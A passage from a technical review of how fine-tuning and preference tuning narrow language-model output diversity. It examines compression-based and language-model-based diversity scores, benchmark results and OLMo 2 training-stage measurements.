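Before fine-tuning, both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones. After fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-4B almost exactly matched the diversity of the human programs, and the other three models were slightly more varied than the human programs. The fall in the Qwen models' diversity was not damage, because it brought them closer to human programmers.

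Errors may account for some of this excess variety. The human programs had all passed the contest's tests, but the model programs only had to parse as Python. Before fine-tuning, only 13.5% of Qwen3.5-4B's outputs did. The models are also hard to compare with each other because they used different default settings and one of them reasoned before answering.

These experiments used SFT on samples from the target, which preference tuning does not do. Skobelev and colleagues point out that more preference data brings a model closer to the optimum set by the reward and the KL penalty. That optimum may be more uniform or more varied than the human target, and if so, no amount of preference data would close the gap.

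The same comparison would work with a compressor. Researchers could collect human answers to the same prompts, match the number and length of the answers, and check whether the model's average NCD is above or below the human average. This would show whether the model's wording is as varied as people's, but a match would not be enough, as the third hypothetical model shows.

### Good answers that all agree

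Accurate or well-liked answers can still contribute to a harmful loss of diversity. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, the final Think model's embedding distance was 78% lower than the base model's, yet a model judge preferred its answers in 94% of comparisons. Like a human annotator, the judge compared individual answers, so it could not penalise repetition between samples. Karouzos and colleagues consider lost diversity most likely to be harmful for contested questions and creative writing.

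They also point out that their measures cannot identify which perspectives a model has lost. A model could drop a minority view without lowering its diversity score, or score much lower and still express every important position. Think's answers on PRISM still contradicted each other slightly more often than they implied each other, but the researchers could not tell whether this reflected different viewpoints or incoherence.

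Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, agree that more uniform output is not a problem in itself, since tuning should make text more accurate and less toxic. They are concerned about the range of ideas people encounter. If many people consult a few models, the topics those models mention most can influence what the public and politicians regard as important. Ten answers about climate change that each recommend solar power may all be sensible, but together they leave out every other response.

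To find out what tuning removes, Peter and colleagues asked base and tuned models from eight families for solutions to climate change. They used 64 versions of the question and sampled 50 answers to each. A language model extracted key terms from the answers, and the researchers sorted these into 48 topics, such as types of climate solution. A statistical model then estimated how tuning changed the frequency of each topic. Using key terms keeps a base model's irrelevant text from counting as diversity, so it filters for quality without an answer key.

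The prompts limited models to one sentence on the "best" or "most promising" solution, which leaves little room for the broad answers that Lake and colleagues observed. A tuned model might name one solution here but discuss ten in a longer reply. The base model is also a debatable target, because it reflects whatever the training data happened to emphasise. Peter and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show whether a topic deserved to be included, and they use the climate literature to judge that.

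## Does a language model make a better compressor for this purpose?

Peter and colleagues had a language model pick out key terms before they counted topics. A language model can also replace gzip as the compressor, because its probabilities determine how many bits a text needs. It can use shared topics and formats, as well as repeated strings, to shorten the encoding. The resulting scores reflect some similarities of meaning that word counts miss, but they also reflect repeated wording, so a low score could come from either.

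### From probabilities to bits

Arithmetic coding turns a model's predictions into a compressed file. It starts with the range from 0 to 1 and gives each possible next token a share of the range equal to its probability. The coder keeps the actual token's share, divides it in the same way for the next token, and repeats this to the end of the text. The width of the final range is the product of the probabilities of the actual tokens, and the file only has to store one number inside that range. If the range is 1/64 wide, this takes about six bits, since 64 is 2⁶.

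A token with probability p therefore costs −log₂ p bits. Suppose that after "Time is a" a model gives "river" a probability of 1/4 and "tailor" a probability of 1/1,024. Then "river" costs 2 bits and "tailor" costs 10. The code length of a whole text is the sum of these costs, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* sets out:

L(x) = −log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁).

According to *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026), the compressed file is at most 2 bits longer than the sum of the negative log-probabilities (base 2) that the model assigns to the text's tokens. Researchers who only want the file's size can therefore compute this sum without creating the file. Training a language model minimises the same sum over the training text, which is why *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) treats language modelling and compression as equivalent.

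*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out that the code length should, strictly speaking, include the model's parameters, because nobody can decode the file without them. Three billion parameters at two bytes each take up about 6 GB, far more than any response set. But if one model scores every set, its parameters add the same amount each time, so we can ignore them when comparing sets.

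### What a model can reuse

Gzip can save space only on repeated strings. A language model given "Time is a river that carries us all" can also raise the probability of "flow", "downstream" and "current" in the next answer. This ability to adapt to earlier text without further training is called in-context learning.

Compressing text into a smaller file does not guarantee a better measure of similarity. In *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification*, the small language model RWKV had a compression ratio (CR) of about 4.0 on both news articles and short encyclopedia entries, compared with 1.3 and 1.2 for gzip. (These figures are converted from the paper's ratios, which divide compressed size by original size.) Yet when the researchers classified texts by normalised compression distance (NCD), RWKV did better than gzip on the news articles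 and worse on the encyclopedia entries. GPT-2 and OPT, two other small models, showed the same pattern.

A good language model can encode most English text in few bits before it has read anything related, but a compression distance depends on how many more bits the model saves after reading the other text.

### A score built from the cost of each response

In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng apply this idea to whole response sets. Their score for n responses to one prompt works as follows:

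1. Put the prompt and all the responses into one text, with labels such as "Response A" and "Response B". A base model reads the text once and gives a log-probability for every token. Adding up the bits for each response and dividing by its length in bytes gives aₖ, the cost per byte of the k-th response after the ones before it.
2. Repeat this with the responses in many random orders and average the costs at each position. The division by length comes before the averaging, so a long response does not count for more than a short one.
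3. Have the model read each response again with only the prompt before it. If h is the average cost per byte, the coherence factor is C = 2^(−h), which is the typical probability that the model assigns to a byte.
4. Multiply the two parts: D = C × aₙ.

The last code length, aₙ, is high if a response is still hard to predict after all the others. Used alone, aₙ would favour gibberish, as NCD does, and the coherence factor is meant to prevent this.

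Scoring the set together also gives a short code length to a response that only combines material from several others, a form of redundancy that average pairwise NCD misses.

The scoring model is a base model because a tuned model's own preferences would affect the measurement. With ten responses and 50 orders, it must process 60 texts per prompt, which is far slower than gzip but feasible on a single graphics processor. Using very few orders is risky. When Khoriaty and colleagues reduced the number from 100 to 3, two of their five kinds of test set changed rank.

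### Sets with known variety

Each of those test sets contained ten responses, and each kind of set had five prompts. The "one mode" sets contained ten paraphrases of the same content. The "several modes" sets mixed five clearly different kinds of response, such as a recipe, a poem and a piece of code. The "scrambled" sets also had five kinds, but with the words jumbled inside a template. The "noise" sets consisted of random characters, and the "mixed" sets combined coherent and incoherent responses.

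The next table gives the results with Qwen2.5-3B, the main scoring model, and the final score with the much older GPT-2.

| Set | Cost alone, a₁ | Cost after nine others, a₁₀ | C | Score D | D with GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 1.13 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Scrambled | 2.36 | 1.40 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Several modes | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| One mode | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
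| Noise | 7.18 | 6.68 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

For the sets with several modes, the coherence factor is 2^(−0.78), or 0.58, and multiplying it by 0.31 gives 0.18. The published values, 0.59 and 0.19, differ slightly because they are averages over the five prompts.

The score gets two important comparisons right. Sets of responses with several modes score about twice as high as sets with one, although both need about the same number of bits per byte when the model encodes each response separately. Noise scores lowest with both scoring models, even though it needs by far the most bits per byte.

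Mixed sets wrongly rank highest with both models, which Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge was not the intention. Their statement that the coherence factor suppresses the scrambled sets is true only with GPT-2. With Qwen, scrambled text scores 0.29, compared with 0.19 for five kinds of readable response.

This follows from the formula. If the responses have nothing in common, reading the others does not help predict any of them, so aₙ equals h and the score is h × 2^(−h). This product rises until h reaches 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits per byte, and then falls. Coherent responses in these tests take about 0.8 bits per byte, which allows a score of 0.46 if they are completely unrelated. Scrambled text at 2.36 bits per byte has the same limit. The coherence factor therefore screens out pure noise but not moderately broken text, and it rewards text for being somewhat less predictable than normal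 prose.

One proposed remedy is to raise C to a power above 1. With the average values in the table, a power of 2 puts the scrambled sets below the sets with several modes, but doing the same for the mixed sets takes a power of about 4.4. At that power, C's contribution would halve if each response, encoded alone, needed just 0.23 more bits per byte, and unusual but well-written text could easily need that many more. Reporting how widely the bits per byte vary between responses is more useful. This spread was highest for the mixed sets with both scoring models, although with Qwen it was nearly as high for the scrambled sets.

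In a larger test, Khoriaty and colleagues drew 20 responses to "Write a short piece about rain" from one to ten modes. The code length of the last response rose steadily, from 9.3 bits with one mode to 77.8 bits with ten. But the modes were formats, such as haiku, recipes and legal disclaimers, which differ in vocabulary and layout as well as content. Gzip might also do well on this test, so the result does not show that the score measures the number of ideas.

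### The human benchmark

Tevet and Berant's benchmark is harder because crowdworkers wrote its repetitive sets by rephrasing one answer five times. The next table shows the accuracy of three measures, which is the share of sets that each measure correctly classifies as varied or repetitive using its best cut-off. Guessing would give about 0.5. The subset is the part of the benchmark that Tevet and Berant balanced against distinct n-grams.

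| Measure | Sentence completions | Replies to comments | Story endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full benchmark** | | | |
| Score D | 0.846 | 0.724 | 0.717 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.897 | 0.830 | 0.867 |
| Distinct n-grams | 0.746 | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| **Subset** | | | |
| Score D | 0.785 | 0.649 | 0.634 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.850 | 0.758 | 0.803 |
| Distinct n-grams | 0.514 | 0.507 | 0.510 |

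The score's best result, 0.846, is 5 points below that of sentence embeddings. On the other two tasks in the full benchmark, the score does slightly worse than counting distinct n-grams. The best evidence in its favour comes from the subset, where it reaches an accuracy of 0.785 on sentence completions. Distinct n-grams are useless there, so the language model has detected something beyond shared word sequences.

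Even these figures may be too favourable, because Khoriaty and colleagues disclose that they chose the formula C × aₙ after seeing how it and other formulas performed on the whole benchmark, with none of it set aside for a fair test.

The choice matters because an incidental pattern in the data helps the coherence factor, C. Crowdworkers who rephrased one of their own story endings tended to pick a specific or dramatic one, such as "He scored winner". In a sample of 200 sets, the first response took an average of 1.15 bits per byte to encode in repetitive sets and 0.98 in varied ones. The repetitive sets therefore have lower coherence, which lowers their scores for a reason unrelated to how similar the answers are. On story endings in the subset, C alone reached an accuracy of 0.643, slightly above the full score, so the part of the formula that compares responses did not improve accuracy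 there. The bits needed to encode the last response alone gave an accuracy of only 0.557.

A larger scoring model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was slightly worse on 11 of 12 classification tasks. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because that model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, and the researchers did not repeat the run after fixing a bug in their code.

### OLMo 2 after each training stage

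Khoriaty and colleagues also applied the formula to OLMo 2, the predecessor of the Olmo 3 models discussed earlier. This is a fairer test because the formula was already fixed. They sampled ten responses per prompt from the 7-billion-parameter base model and from the versions released after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The prompts were 200 general instructions from AlpacaEval and 100 from NoveltyBench.

Longer responses compress to fewer bits per byte because the model has more earlier text from the same response to predict from. To remove this effect, the researchers cut all 40 responses to a prompt to the length of the shortest. They dropped prompts where this left fewer than 50 bytes, which removed 50 AlpacaEval prompts and 61 NoveltyBench prompts.

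| Stage | AlpacaEval (150 prompts) | NoveltyBench (39 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| RLVR | 0.281 | 0.303 |

The score falls at every stage on both sets of prompts. On AlpacaEval, SFT accounts for about three quarters of the total drop and DPO for most of the rest. Similarly, the Think models in the Olmo 3 study lost most of their embedding distance before preference tuning began.

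The statistics for the step from SFT to DPO contain an error. The text describes the drop as significant on both sets of prompts, but the table gives a p-value of 1.0 for AlpacaEval, which would mean no evidence of a drop. The table's other figures support the text. The average drop is 0.675 times its standard deviation across 150 prompts, or about eight standard errors above zero. Repeating the test on uncut responses also gave p-values below 10⁻¹³ for every planned comparison. The 1.0 is probably missing an exponent. The abstract for the paper's 2026 workshop presentation still reports a drop at every stage.

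The meaning of the drop is less certain, because the score could also fall if SFT made each response more predictable without making the responses more alike. Responses that take 0.45 bits per byte to encode and have nothing in common would score 0.33, the same as the SFT model. Greater predictability is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the paper describes the tuned models' responses as needing fewer bits than the base model's only from the second response onwards. But it could still explain part of it. Comparing a₁ with a₁₀ at each stage would separate the two effects.

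Cutting the responses also changes what the score measures. The shortest of 40 responses may be only a sentence long, and then the comparison covers just the openings. Tuned models often open in a formulaic way, such as by restating the request, which would lower the score even if the rest of each answer were different. The score also drops for the uncut responses, which suggests that openings don't fully explain the drop, but length can affect that comparison.

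### Can the score tell ideas from wording?

The OLMo 2 results cannot show whether the score distinguishes collapse from redundancy, because a lexical measure and a measure based on sentence embeddings also fell. The synthetic sets don't show it either, because they include paraphrases of one idea but no set with different ideas in a shared template.

The score may well rank these two hard cases in the wrong order, rating one idea in many wordings as more diverse than several ideas in one template when coherence is equal. If the model's context already contains "Time is a teacher that tests us all" and "Time is a tailor that alters us all", the template of "Time is a thief that robs us all" is predictable, and only "thief" and "robs" take many bits to encode. If the whole sentence takes 15 bits, that is 0.45 bits for each of its 33 bytes. If the context instead contains several river metaphors,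 they make another river metaphor likely, but they don't make the particular words of "The hours flow downstream and take everyone along" easy to predict. If that sentence takes 35 bits, that is 0.70 bits for each of its 50 bytes.

The bit counts are assumed, but a better model cannot entirely remove the problem. Even a perfect predictor that is given the idea needs bits to encode free choices of wording, and the ideal information distance includes those bits too. A language model shrinks the gap between wording and meaning because it can predict likely paraphrases, but it still produces one total for both.

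The result also depends on the scoring model. GPT-2 and Qwen give different diversity rankings for scrambled text and several readable modes. Conditioning on a response in one format shortened the encoding of an unrelated response in another format by an average of 1.9 bits with Qwen but lengthened it by 3.7 bits with GPT-2. Among Llama models, the effect changed from a 4.9-bit increase at 1 billion parameters to a 2.1-bit reduction at 70 billion. Scores from different models therefore can't be compared.

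Changing the scoring model can reverse whether human or machine text appears more diverse. In *Surprisal reveals diversity gaps in image captioning*, Ilinykh and Dobnik compared human captions with those from five vision-and-language models. They measured diversity by how much token surprisal, the negative log of the probability the scoring model assigns to each token, varied within a set of captions. With a simple model trained on captions, the human captions varied about twice as much as the machine ones. With a general language model, the machine captions varied more. Their measure differs from the OLMo 2 score, but both depend on the probabilities assigned by a single model.

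The score also depends on the number of responses. If there are too few, the score is too high because they don't contain enough repetition for the model to predict the next response. The score falls as more are added, even for a varied set, because the earlier responses come to include examples of every common type. The benchmark used 5 responses per set, the OLMo 2 experiment 10 and the rain experiment 20, so their scores are not comparable.

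Dividing by length doesn't make responses of different lengths comparable either. Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues found in *Diverse, not Short* that common diversity measures systematically favour shorter outputs. Bits per byte has the same bias, because in a short response the model has less earlier text to help it predict what follows.

### Why OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 gave different results

On OLMo 2, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), embedding distance and the language-model score all indicated that diversity fell. On Olmo 3, EAD usually rose while embedding distance fell. The type of prompt does not fully explain this difference. The closest match to AlpacaEval in the Olmo 3 study is Alpaca, another set of general instructions. On Alpaca, the final Instruct model's EAD was 0.52, compared with 0.51 for the base model, but its embedding distance was about two thirds lower.

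Length is the most likely reason. Karouzos and colleagues allowed each output to run to 32,768 tokens and scored complete answers, so outputs could easily be long enough to contain the loops that lower a base model's EAD. In the OLMo 2 experiment, all the responses to a prompt were cut to the length of the shortest one. This would usually remove a loop that begins after a few sentences, so EAD would mostly measure what the responses share.

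Temperature probably also contributed, because the Olmo 3 study sampled the base model at 0.6 instead of the recommended 1.0, and low temperatures encourage loops. But using the recommended settings closed only a small part of the gap in EAD on stories, so temperature is not the whole explanation.

The models also had different training, and Olmo 3's reasoning examples could have given it a wider vocabulary than OLMo 2 gained from its own post-training. However, Guo and colleagues found that DPO increased the range of words in an earlier OLMo model too.

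Researchers can test these explanations without training any models, because Khoriaty and colleagues have released all the OLMo 2 responses. They could compute EAD and the compression ratio on both the complete texts and the shortened ones. If tuning raises EAD in the complete texts but lowers it in the shortened ones, length explains the disagreement. If EAD falls in both, the cause is more likely to be the sampling settings or the models themselves.
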